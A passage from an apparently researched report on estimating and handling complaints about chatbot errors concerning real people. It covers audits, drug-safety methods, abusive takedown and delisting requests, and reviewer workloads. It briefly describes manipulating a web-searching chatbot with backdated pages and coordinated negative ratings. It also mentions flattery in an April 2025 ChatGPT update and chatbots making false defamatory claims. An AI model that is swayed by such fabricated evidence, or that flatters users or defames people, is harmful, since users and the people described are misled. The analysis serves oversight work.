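The reporting rate, λ, also gives an estimate of what share of problems go unreported. A problem that lasts T days goes unreported with probability e^(−λT). At 0.1 reports a day, that probability is 37 per cent for a problem that lasts ten days and 5 per cent for one that lasts thirty.

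Liu and colleagues estimated that in New York, the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, and richer areas with more graduates and more white residents tended to be faster. Areas with higher reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer known incidents per tree, so the number of incidents would have misled a city that used it to judge people's willingness to report.

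The method suits AI errors that many people can see. Several former customers of Wolf River Electric saw Google's false claim about a lawsuit, and any of them could have reported it. If Google recorded such reports and matched different wordings of the same claim, it could estimate how quickly people report false search summaries.

When only one user sees a chatbot's answer, nobody else can report an error in it. A method that estimates the reporting rate from duplicate reports would therefore give a rate of zero, even if every user reported every error. The affected person can't solve this by writing several times, because her reports are not independent of one another. New York's parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details so that they could remove repeat reports from the same person. The researchers also warn that the method does not easily handle private problems,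 such as bed bugs in a flat.

News coverage can make the method fail in the opposite direction. One viral post about a false claim may bring in a hundred reports in a day. The company would then overestimate how readily people report errors and conclude that it was missing very few.

### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators have the most experience with voluntary reports that cover only part of a problem. Doctors and patients can report a suspected adverse reaction, meaning a harmful effect of a medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared official reports with the results of intensive data collection. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 95 per cent in five hospital studies that looked at them separately.

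A company can't simply borrow a correction factor from medicine, because the share of reactions that go unreported varies too much between studies. If 94 per cent go unreported, the number of reports should be multiplied by about 17, since 1 / 0.06 is about 17. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so 200 reports would represent about 1,100 reactions at the low end and 10,000 at the high end.

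Reports can also give a distorted picture of how serious the errors are. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compared voluntary reporting with active monitoring of reactions to cancer drugs in a Chinese hospital system. Voluntary reports captured 15 mild and 15 severe reactions, while active monitoring found 95 mild and 20 severe ones and detected reactions 6.5 days earlier on average.

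Drug-safety researchers can't calculate how common a reaction is from reports alone, so they look for drugs and reactions that are reported together unusually often. A standard measure is the reporting odds ratio. The same calculation works for complaints about chatbots, as in this invented example.

| | Complaints about a false criminal record | Complaints about other errors |
|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 30 | b = 70 |
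| Other models | c = 100 | d = 900 |

The reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 × 900) / (70 × 100) ≈ 3.9

The odds that a complaint concerns a false criminal record are nearly four times as high for the new model as for the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.4 to 6.2. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule for flagging a combination, which requires at least three reports and a lower end of the interval above 1, and this combination meets both conditions.

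If people are ten times as likely to complain about the new model, whatever the error, a and b both grow tenfold and the ratio stays the same. The ratio can therefore reveal a new type of fault even when overall coverage is unknown.

But if the new model makes twice as many errors of every kind, a and b both double and the ratio again stays the same, so a general decline in accuracy would not show up. An improvement can also look like a new fault. If the developer halves the other errors, b falls from 70 to 35 and the ratio rises to 7.7, although the model produces no more false criminal records than before. A news story about false criminal records could also raise a without any change in the model.

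Cutroneo and colleagues treat a high ratio as a reason to read the individual reports, not as a measure of risk. The FDA, the American drug regulator, warns that its database contains duplicate and unverified reports and that nobody can use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that AI has no public reporting system in mainstream use comparable to those in medicine. They say the large number of users posting about flattery helped OpenAI notice the problem in its April 2025 update. Social media can expose faults that affect many people and produce funny or alarming screenshots, but it seldom exposes an error about one little-known person. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends government reporting systems modeled on those in medicine. These would have to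 specify what people report, who must or may report it, and who receives the information. They would collect more cases but still could not count the errors that nobody reports.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate those errors, a company has to check answers that nobody complained about. It can draw a random sample of answers about people, excluding any that led to a complaint, and have assessors check the claims against reliable records. The sample size it needs is

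n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 2 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

Suppose the chatbot gave a million answers about people last month and the company received 200 correct complaints, each about a different answer. Assessors check 753 of the other answers and find errors in 15, or 2 per cent. The company can estimate that there were about 20,000 errors and that coverage was about 1 per cent, or between 0.7 and 2 per cent allowing for the margin of error. If there had been only 2,000 errors, the assessors would probably have found one or two, so an audit of this size can distinguish between the two explanations for the 200 complaints.

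Estimating the same 2 per cent rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take a much larger sample, about 18,800 answers. The assessors also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly marked 1 per cent of the correct answers as errors, the estimate would rise from 2 to almost 3 per cent, and a larger sample would not fix that.

Assessors won't be able to check some claims without help from the person described. If they find 15 errors among the 753 answers but can't verify another 150, the true error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2 to 22 per cent. The company should publish that range instead of counting unverified answers as correct. It could also invite a random sample of people to check answers about themselves, as the FTC's researchers did with credit reports. But if few accept, as happened in that research, self-selection could again bias the results, this time through who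 agrees to take part.

If users ask mostly about celebrities, a random sample of answers will mostly describe celebrities, about whom the model has learned a lot. To learn how it describes people with little presence on the web, the company needs a separate sample of about the same size for them. Sampling would also intrude on users' privacy, because assessors would read answers from their private chats. Removing the user's identity and everything unrelated to the person described would reduce the intrusion.

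OpenAI has measured errors in ordinary use without relying on complaints. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for several older models, including GPT-5-Thinking, which made at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8 per cent of its answers, and the earlier o3, which did so in 22.0 per cent. These figures cover all subjects, so a similar measurement for answers about private individuals would be far more useful for estimating how many of those people never complain.

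### Gaps in user ratings and expert labels

User ratings are also self-selected. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system in which only 34 per cent of ratings were positive, although the paper estimates that 83 per cent of the system's answers were good. That gap could arise if unhappy users were about nine and a half times as likely as happy ones to leave a rating.

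The two Cisco researchers then simulated selective ratings on a public collection of chatbot answers, using GPT-4's scores in place of the truth. The simple average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction that grouped answers by topic reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how readily people leave good and bad ratings. Without it, every version they tried was off by 22 to 33 points because different combinations of quality and willingness to rate fitted the data equally well, which is also why the 200 complaints are ambiguous.

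Even a perfect correction for who leaves ratings would not uncover a false biography that users believed.

The gaps in expert labels depend on which answers the company chooses to have labelled. Developers often pick difficult cases, where a new model is most likely to fail. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it built one set of tests for prohibited content around cases its existing models had handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests are good for comparing models on known weaknesses, but they can miss types of error that nobody has thought to look for.

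| Signal | Errors about third parties that it misses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from affected people | Errors they never discover or do not report | Random audit and an easier complaints process |
| User ratings | False claims that users believe, or notice but do not rate | Checks by someone who knows the facts |
| Expert labels on chosen cases | Types of error outside the chosen cases | Labels on randomly drawn answers |
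| Expert labels on a random sample | Very rare errors and facts that no record contains | Larger samples and help from the people described |

A random sample gives the best estimate of how many errors there are, but it finds few of them. In the example above, the audit found 15 false answers and the complaints revealed 200. A company that replaced its complaints process with audits would know its error rate much better but correct far fewer errors.

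## False, strategic and organised complaints

The complaints process that finds these errors also lets people influence what an AI system tells others about them, and some will use it to hide the truth. Search engines and video sites have dealt with such complaints for many years, and their experience is the best available guide to what a chatbot company should expect.

### Why people send bad complaints

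People who complain because of an honest mistake gain nothing from it, so they have little reason to persist once someone shows them the record. A dentist, for example, may misremember the year she qualified or think a sentence about her business partner is about her.

Selective complaints are harder to spot because each one is correct. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors that flatter people and 100 that make them look worse. People report 20 of the unflattering errors and none of the flattering ones. The precision of these complaints is 100 per cent, but after the company corrects the 20 errors, 56 per cent of the remaining 180 are flattering. Requests to remove true facts can have a similar effect. If the dentist gets the chatbot to leave out a fine for poor record-keeping but keep her award for patient care, every sentence about her is true, but patients still get too favourable an impression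 of her.

A dentist who lost her licence may deny it when a chatbot accurately reports the loss. She can lie more convincingly because she knows which records an outsider could find and which minor error in the chatbot's answer might discredit the rest.

Other false complaints come from impostors, such as a rival practice that writes in the dentist's name. Some also come from rivals who complain openly, for instance by claiming that she never won the award.

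On average, lying pays if

qG > c + dF

where G is the gain from a successful complaint, q is the chance of success, c is the cost of complaining, F is the penalty for lying and d is the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a true report about her licence costs the dentist £20,000 a year in lost patients, and a complaint takes an hour that she values at £50. With no penalty, lying pays if more than one false complaint in 400 succeeds. The dentist is the best witness and has the strongest motive to lie for the same reason, which is that the answer is about her own life. Most people would probably not lie even then, but a company can't tell from the complaint alone who would.

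### European delisting requests

Since the Costeja González ruling in 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove results that appear in searches for their names. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, analysed the requests that Google, their employer, received in the first five years. About 503,000 requesters asked Google to remove 3.2 million web pages from these results, and it agreed to remove 44.5 per cent of them.

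The other 55.5 per cent were not all bad complaints. From 2016, when reviewers began recording reasons, Google rejected 25.8 per cent of requests because of errors such as an incomplete web address. It refused others because the public had an interest in the information, even if the requester was honest. The results by type of page show how often people tried to remove information that others might need.

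| Content of the page | Pages requested | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Home address, contact details or personal images | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Political activity or criticism of it | 48,784 | 3.4% |

People asked Google to remove more pages about professional wrongdoing than pages with their personal details, but the crime and professional wrongdoing categories both include acquittals as well as convictions. Google removed 13.2 per cent of the pages that politicians and officials asked it to remove, compared with 46.5 per cent for private individuals.

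The busiest 1,000 requesters, or 0.2 per cent, made 16.3 per cent of the requests and obtained 23.4 per cent of the removals. Most were law firms and reputation management agencies, which people pay to improve what others find about them online. The group's success rate works out at about 64 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for everyone else. They may choose stronger cases or present them better. A company should therefore not assume that frequent complainants are dishonest, but it should expect people who can afford an agency to get more unflattering information removed than people who can't.

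Bertram and colleagues also describe a businessman who deceived Google's reviewers. He had a conviction for benefit fraud and sent papers that appeared to show a court had acquitted him, so Google removed 150 pages. He later asked it to remove pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. That request led the reviewers to check his earlier papers again, which they might well not have done otherwise. They found that the papers were forged and restored all 150 pages.

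The other requester had two recent convictions for domestic violence. The first was "spent", meaning that local law no longer treated it as part of the person's active record. The requester told Google only about this conviction and said that all the pages were about it. A reviewer who checked only that claim about the first conviction would have confirmed that it was spent.

By February 2025, Google had received requests to delist 6.8 million pages and had removed content in 51.3 per cent of the cases it had decided, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. In Poland, requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025. Polskie Radio reports that most concerned links to false content and that companies were using the system more. During the period of the 2019 study, people made every decision. Software now sorts the requests first and can handle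 the straightforward ones, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*.

### Copyright notices

Someone who wants to suppress an article may find copyright law more useful than privacy law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects a website from liability if it promptly removes material after a copyright notice. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* explains that companies therefore have little reason to question a notice, since investigating costs money and deleting is safe. The same incentive probably explains why X acted on Li Qiwei and colleagues' copyright reports, and it helps dishonest complainants just as much.

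For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) had legal researchers read a random sample of 1,827 removal requests (*Takedown in two worlds*, Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017) from a set of more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's web search. Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material to be removed did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set.

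Most of these faults may not have been deliberate, since all the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems. A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70 per cent raised serious questions. One person sent 53 per cent of all the requests in this sample, and Urban and colleagues judged all of hers probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to about 36 per cent. Because one person can make a complaints channel look nearly twice as unreliable as it is, a company should report how many people complained as well as how many complaints it received.

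Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* separates abusive removal requests from those with other faults. It counts a request as abusive if reviewers think the sender probably made a false claim of ownership. The figures below are shares of the videos that people asked YouTube to remove between July and December 2023.

| Tool | Access | Abusive | Otherwise invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% |
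| Copyright Match Tool | Limited | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | Limited | 0.00% | 1.34% |

Screening who can use a tool probably explains part of the difference, but users of the restricted tools also have more experience with copyright. The figures include only the abuse that reviewers noticed, but on the form open to everyone, honest confusion was about as common as suspected dishonesty. An AI company's complaints form also has to be open to everyone, because nobody can predict whom a chatbot will describe.

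Microsoft reports that in the first half of 2026 Bing accepted 99.71 per cent of the 254.7 million web addresses in copyright removal requests that had passed a preliminary review. If only 3 per cent of the addresses submitted were wrongly included, Bing rejected fewer than one in ten of the wrong ones. A chatbot company that granted complaints this readily would give people very little reason to tell the truth.

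### Organised false notices

Lumen, a database at Harvard, collects removal requests that companies choose to share. Between June 2019 and January 2022, it received almost 34,000 notices that appeared to be part of a deliberate attempt to abuse copyright law.

1. Someone copies the article they want to suppress onto another website.
2. They give the copy an earlier date than the original.
3. They send a notice claiming that the original infringes the copyright in the copy.

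Masson, writing for Osgoode Hall Law School, describes a critic of cryptocurrencies who lost his entire blog after a supposed news company used this method against several of his articles. In *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), Tax Policy Associates recounts a similar attempt against its own article about a PR firm and complains that Google trusts notices from companies that do not exist. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal found hundreds of such cases, and Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings.

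Reputation managers favour copyright takedown notices because they are cheap and work well, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* summarises a 2023 investigation based on leaked documents from Eliminalia, a Spanish firm that said it removed "unwanted and erroneous information". Eliminalia's clients included scammers and convicted criminals. Lumen's *Takedowns* describes a later campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian, which may have used automated notices.

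Businesses have also used false notices against competitors. In November 2023 Google sued two residents of Vietnam and others, alleging that they had used 65 accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023) reports that they sometimes posed as large companies such as Amazon. According to Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, the notices led to the removal of more than 100,000 businesses' websites.

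The backdating trick would be easy to use against chatbots that search the web. A dentist who had lost her licence could publish a page saying a tribunal had cleared her, date it last year, and send the link as evidence. A chatbot might then find the same page and use it to "correct" its answer.

### How people can manipulate ratings and labels

A user rating takes a second and often requires no proof of identity. The dentist could ask about herself from several accounts and give a thumbs-down whenever the answer mentions her lost licence. A complaint at least contains a claim that the company can check, whereas her ratings would look the same as those of users who disliked the answer's style.

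Little-known people are the easiest targets. If users rate 0.6 per cent of answers, as they did with one coding assistant, 1,000 answers about a dentist would receive six ratings, and ten dishonest ratings would outnumber them. A million answers about a famous politician would receive 6,000, so ten more would hardly matter. Research published in 2025 found that feedback from one user can alter a model's answers for other users. A company can limit how much each account's ratings count, but this does little if new accounts are free.

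An outsider would find it much harder to pose as an expert appointed by the company. The greater risk is that the assessors depend on the company for their income. Assessors paid per answer earn more by checking each one less carefully, and those on staff may hesitate to fail a model that managers want to release. Even honest labels are of little use if managers disregard them, as OpenAI did when its testers doubted the April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

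Pressure on assessors is more effective when there are few of them. If three assessors decide by majority, anyone who can influence two of them decides every case. Companies can hire some assessors from outside and hide from all assessors which version of a model produced each answer. Companies can also mix in answers with known errors to find assessors who have stopped paying attention, though they then pay for work that finds no new errors.

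### Whether identity checks solve the problem

Proof of identity seems an obvious defence, but it stops only one of the main kinds of bad complaint.

| Bad complaint | Does proof of identity stop it? | More useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Show the person the record and ask again |
| Selective complaint | No | Check the whole answer, including its flattering parts |
| Lie by the person described | No | Confirm the facts with an independent source |
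| Complaint by an impostor | Usually | Proof of identity |
| Lie by a rival under their own name | No | Ask for evidence and look for a conflict of interest |

Google requires anyone who asks it to remove search results to verify their identity with a document, but a passport does not show whether a court acquitted its holder. The man who forged his acquittal and the person with two convictions for domestic violence apparently both gave their true identities.

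Identity checks are more useful for making other defences work. A company can't count complaints per person if the same person can return under 65 names, and it can't penalise someone for lying without knowing who they are.

The checks also keep out honest people, as OpenAI's do when people have common names. Suppose 100 people want to correct real but minor errors, and a correction is worth £30 to each of them. Another 20 want to remove true facts, and each expects to gain £200 after allowing for the chance of failure. If complaining costs each person £10 in time and trouble, all 120 complain and 83 per cent of the complaints are valid. If an identity check raises the cost to £50, the 100 honest people give up and only the 20 false complaints remain.

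Real groups would not divide so neatly, but a check that places the same burden on everyone can lower precision whenever liars have more at stake than honest people. Better defences place a heavy burden on liars but only a light one on honest people.

### Documents and reproduction

Documentary evidence can meet that standard. A licensed dentist can send a link to her entry in the official register within a minute, while an unlicensed one has to forge something. But once companies treat a type of document as decisive, people have a reason to forge it.

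Eugene Volokh, who proposed the notice-and-blocking rule for libel by AI, used Lumen to examine court orders that people had sent to Google. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* reports that nearly 200 of 700 orders over four years were fraudulent or highly suspicious, including at least 80 forgeries. A company that accepted them all without checking would have relied on a dubious order more than a quarter of the time.

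Some forgers altered real orders with image-editing software. Others obtained real orders dishonestly, by suing fake defendants or by winning a judgment without telling the defendant about the case. A judge did issue these orders, and a phone call to the court would confirm them, so a reviewer also has to find out whether anyone argued the other side. That check takes longer, which is reasonable when someone wants to remove a conviction but excessive for a complaint about a date of birth.

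A rival could also invent a chatbot answer, or ask for a made-up scandal and then crop the question out of the screenshot. The company can expose both by trying to reproduce the answer with an ordinary question, asked many times, and by asking for a link to the full chat. But reproducing an answer provides no evidence about whether it is true. If a chatbot correctly reports that the dentist lost her licence, it will probably do so again when the company tests it.

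### Notice and appeal

A company that hears only from the complainant is likely to miss facts the complainant leaves out. When Google removes a page from results for someone's name, it tries to notify the website's owner, who can ask Google to reconsider. Google does not share any of the complainant's personal data with the owner, to protect the complainant's privacy. The owner knows that a page has disappeared from some searches but may have to guess who objected and why.

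When a chatbot cites a newspaper article, the company could likewise ask the newspaper whether it stands by the story. This takes some time and may draw a journalist's attention to something the complainant hoped people would forget. Many chatbot answers cite no source, however, so nobody outside the company has a stake in defending them. If the company wrongly removes a true statement that the dentist lost her licence, it harms future patients, who do not know that anything is missing. For serious claims, the company could assign one reviewer to look for evidence that the chatbot was right.

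Appeals help only if people use them. The online services that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally said the DMCA's procedure for contesting a notice was impractical and rarely used. On YouTube, uploaders contested 7.5 per cent of removals through the public form. YouTube forwarded only 21.4 per cent of these objections to whoever had requested the removal, and rejected most of the rest because they were incomplete or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material.

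YouTube's automatic copyright matching system, Content ID, generated over a billion claims in the same six months. Uploaders disputed 0.41 per cent of them and won about two thirds of those disputes, because the claimant either dropped the claim or did not reply in time. The undisputed claims were probably sounder on average, since people tend to dispute the ones that look wrong. But with so few disputes, a company can't treat the lack of a complaint as proof that a removal was right.

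### Rate limits and penalties

Limiting the number of complaints makes large campaigns harder to run. The people Google sued targeted about 1,800 web addresses per account. With a limit of 100 per account, they would have needed about 1,170 accounts instead of 65. That is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get. The same limit would have stopped the busiest requesters in the European delisting study, whose requests were more successful than average. A chatbot may repeat a false accusation in hundreds of wordings, so a sensible limit would count all complaints about the same claim as one.

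Penalties are useful only if a company can find the offender and is willing to act. Under American law, a person who knowingly misrepresents a copyright claim is liable for damages. The digital rights group EFF (2020) argues that the law has not curbed abuse. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California permanently forbade the defendants to send false notices. The defendants never appeared in court, so it is hard to know whether the order deterred them.

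Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must consider how many submissions were unfounded, what share of the person's total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Because the share counts, a law firm that gets 20 of its 1,000 notices wrong is in a much stronger position than someone who sends only 20 and gets them all wrong.

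Article 23 would have done little about the man who forged his acquittal, because his request did not look unfounded. The article also applies only to online platforms, which store users' material and show it to the public. So it would cover complaints about Grok's posts on X, but it does not obviously cover complaints about a private answer from ChatGPT.

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request for access, correction or erasure, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The organisation has to prove that it is. Many people assumed that only repeated requests could be excessive, until a dispute over an optician's newsletter reached the EU's highest court.

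A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and 13 days later asked for the data it held on him. The optician refused, citing published reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal. On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even a first request can be abusive if its purpose is to create grounds for compensation instead of finding out how the company uses the data (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). It left the German court to decide whether this man's request was abusive.

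HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that intent matters more than the number of requests. datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* expects companies to find the test hard to meet. The ruling's factors for judging intent also favour affected third parties. They include whether the person chose to hand over their data and how soon they then asked for access to it. The optician's subscriber entered his own details, whereas someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen never gave OpenAI the material for a false murder story.

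The court added that people must show they actually suffered damage, and that they get no compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of that damage. By the same reasoning, someone who coaxes a chatbot into defaming him and then demands money should not be compensated.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader exception to the right of access. It would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Organisations would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change can take effect.

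This wording could apply to more than compensation schemes. The Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam wanted their data partly to challenge how Uber had treated them at work, and a company could call that a purpose other than data protection. The court's narrower test is better for oversight because it lets a company refuse a request from someone who manufactures a grievance, but not from someone seeking evidence for a real one.

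## The number of complaints and the cost of checking them

A company can't tell at first whether a complaint is honest or correct, so someone has to check it. The amount of work depends on how many complaints arrive and how long each one takes to check.

OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests in 2024, as well as 751,976 deletion requests and 1,633,986 access requests. These totals cover "all users globally" and do not separate requests about ChatGPT's answers from requests about account details. OpenAI's page with these totals is dated 9 June 2026 but has no figures for 2025.

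If OpenAI's access requests divide as xAI's do, software rather than staff may have handled nearly all 1.6 million of them. xAI's *CCPA Transparency Report* counts 229,589 downloads that US users made through their account settings in 2025, but only 20 requests for information that Californians sent to its privacy team. California's smaller population explains only a small part of the gap.

xAI also received 65 deletion requests and no correction requests from people who identified themselves as Californians. In the same year, Campact took xAI to court over a false statement by Grok, so the lack of requests is not evidence that the chatbot made no errors. Correction requests are rare elsewhere too. In 2025 Californians sent the software company Oracle 4 correction requests and 1,159 deletion requests, according to Oracle's *CCPA Annual Consumer Privacy Reporting*. PwC's *California consumer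 request metrics* shows none and 6,193 for the accounting firm. OpenAI's ratio of one correction to ten deletions is much higher, perhaps because users can correct their own details within ChatGPT.

### Caseloads at regulators

Regulators publish better figures, though these cover every kind of data protection problem, from doorbell cameras to unanswered access requests. The table uses the *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the most relevant regulator for ChatGPT. In that report, a "case" is any contact that needs more than a first reply, including a request for advice. The 2024 figure for new formal complaints is calculated from the reported increase.

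| Ireland | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 11,091 | 16,160 | +45% |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 | +12% |
| New formal complaints | about 2,670 | 3,385 | +27% |
| Formal complaints concluded | 2,357 | 2,569 | +9% |

The Irish regulator received 4,426 more cases in 2025 than it concluded. At that year's pace, it would need four and a half months to conclude those extra cases, even if it received no new ones.

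Contacts to the regulator have kept growing. In the first months of 2026 they were 60 per cent above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). At that rate, the regulator would receive about 17,700 cases in a year. By the end of June it expected more than 20,000, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). If it receives 20,000 and again concludes 12 per cent more than the year before, its backlog will grow by almost 6,900 cases.

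The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 133 admissible complaints in 2025, up from 108. It received another 2,725 that were outside its remit, up from 555 in 2024. Most of these concerned companies, national authorities or international organisations. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) links the increase to AI tools that send people to the wrong regulator. Staff replied to all 2,725. They concluded 79 admissible complaints and had 180 open at the end of the year, which is more than two years' work at that rate.

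Complaints also rose at other European authorities. According to Gore-Langton's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026), the Dutch authority received over 13,500 complaints and tips, 75 per cent more than in 2024. It intervened in about a third of them and opened 29 deeper investigations. Poland's authority received almost 13,000 complaints of all kinds, up 61 per cent, according to Gontarek's *UODO* (2026), although the article's headline is about complaints against AI. Complaints rose by 40 per cent in Luxembourg, according to Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026), and by more than two thirds in Belgium, according to BRF's *Datenschutzbehörde meldet deutlich mehr Beschwerden wegen Verstößen*.

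Greece's data protection authority issued the bleakest statement. Koumpouras (2026), in *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων*, reported in October that the authority has few specialists, cannot finish all its cases soon and expects no noticeable improvement for at least a year. The closed cases that noyb had brought in Greece had already taken an average of one year and nine months.

### Complaints drafted with AI

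A person deciding whether to complain weighs the likely benefit against the effort. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) divides that effort into learning the rules, completing the paperwork and coping with repeated contact with officials. A chatbot can reduce all three, but it does not comparably reduce the work of the official who receives the complaint and still has to establish whether it is true.

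Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. Ten involved complaints to regulators. In almost every case, people used AI to write the text and did the rest themselves. Some services received more requests, some received more complicated ones, and some received both.

Longer complaints take more time to review even if their number stays the same. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads a 150-word complaint in under 40 seconds and a 3,000-word one in 12 minutes. If all of OpenAI's 76,626 correction requests were 3,000 words long, reading them once would occupy eight or nine people for a year. Staff at Ireland's Data Protection Commission can sometimes recognise AI drafting because people paste in the chatbot's whole reply, including their own question. One of its commissioners asked complainants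 to send "something short and to the point". The Commission also warns that AI-written complaints are often inaccurate or invalid, which can delay the complainant's case.

AI probably explains only part of the increase. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method cannot establish causes, and the head of the Dutch authority credited greater awareness of privacy rights. More than 400 of the Dutch complaints came from a single data breach at a medical laboratory. In Ireland, new cases rose by about 5,070 but new formal complaints by only about 720, or one for every seven additional cases, which suggests that many of the additional cases were weak or only requests for advice. Some cases that arrived late in the year may since have become formal complaints.

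The same tools help people who would otherwise have stayed silent. According to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, some people learned from AI tools that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, existed. Complaints to that office rose by 54 per cent in 2025. The Greek authority also accepts that AI can help people organise and word a complaint, which matters to those who write poorly, aren't fluent in the form's language or can't afford a lawyer.

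In the earlier example of 20,000 errors, half of the people who recognised an error knew where to report it, and half of those who started a complaint finished it. If AI help raised both shares to 80 per cent, the company would receive 512 complaints instead of 200. The 18,000 people who never learned of the error would still not complain, and people with false complaints would get the same help with their writing.

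### How many staff it takes

By the simplest estimate, 76,626 requests at 30 minutes each would take about 38,300 hours. That is full-time work for about 21 people, at roughly 1,800 hours a year each.

Half an hour is enough to read a complaint, query the model and look at a certificate. It is not enough to ask a court whether an acquittal is genuine and wait for the answer. Let N be the number of requests, t the hours that every request needs, s the share that needs evidence from outside, and T the extra hours for each of those. Then

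total hours = N × (t + sT)

The table gives the number of full-time staff for N = 76,626 and T = 4 hours.

| Time for every request | No outside evidence | 10% need it | 20% need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 24 | 41 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 38 | 55 |
| 2 hours | 85 | 102 | 119 |

If every request gets a 30-minute first check and a fifth of requests also need outside evidence, that fifth accounts for most of the work. Halving the share that needs outside evidence would save 17 staff, while cutting the first check to 10 minutes would save 14, so a company gains more from getting a good document at the start than from reading faster.

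These totals are almost certainly too high for complaints about ChatGPT's answers. If only 1 per cent of the requests were about answers, one person could deal with them in about seven months, even if a fifth of them needed outside evidence.

Each case could also take much longer. About a quarter of the Irish regulator's 295 staff, or 74 people, deal directly with complaints. If they handled all 11,734 cases that it concluded in 2025, each case took about 11 hours. If they worked only on the 2,569 formal complaints, each took about 52 hours. A company should need less time because regulators have to hear both sides and apply the law, but 30 minutes is optimistic for a disputed accusation.

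Money is not the main obstacle for a large company. The Irish regulator had €19.4 million for pay in 2025, or about €66,000 per employee. At that rate, 21 reviewers would cost €1.4 million a year and 55 would cost €3.6 million. The regulator is less able to expand, since its total funding rose by only about €1 million in 2025 while its new cases rose by 45 per cent.

### Cost compared with ratings and expert labels

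A user rating takes almost no effort to collect, while a complaint can take months to resolve. But the comparison changes if one counts the hours needed to find each real error. If a check takes h hours and a share p of the checked items contain an error, finding one error takes h/p hours on average.

Suppose, as before, that a chatbot gives a million answers about people in a month and 2 per cent contain an error. The company receives 400 complaints, half of them correct. Users rate 0.6 per cent of the answers, the same share as for the coding assistant, and experts check 753 answers drawn at random. A check takes 30 minutes, plus four hours of outside work in a fifth of cases, for an average of 1.3 hours. The ratings column is based on the assumption that users can't tell which claims about a stranger are false, so rated answers contain no more errors than others.

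| | Complaints | User ratings | Expert labels on random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to check | 400 | 6,000 | 753 |
| Hours of checking | 520 | 7,800 | 979 |
| Errors found | 200 | 120 | 15 |
| Hours per error | 2.6 | 65 | 65 |
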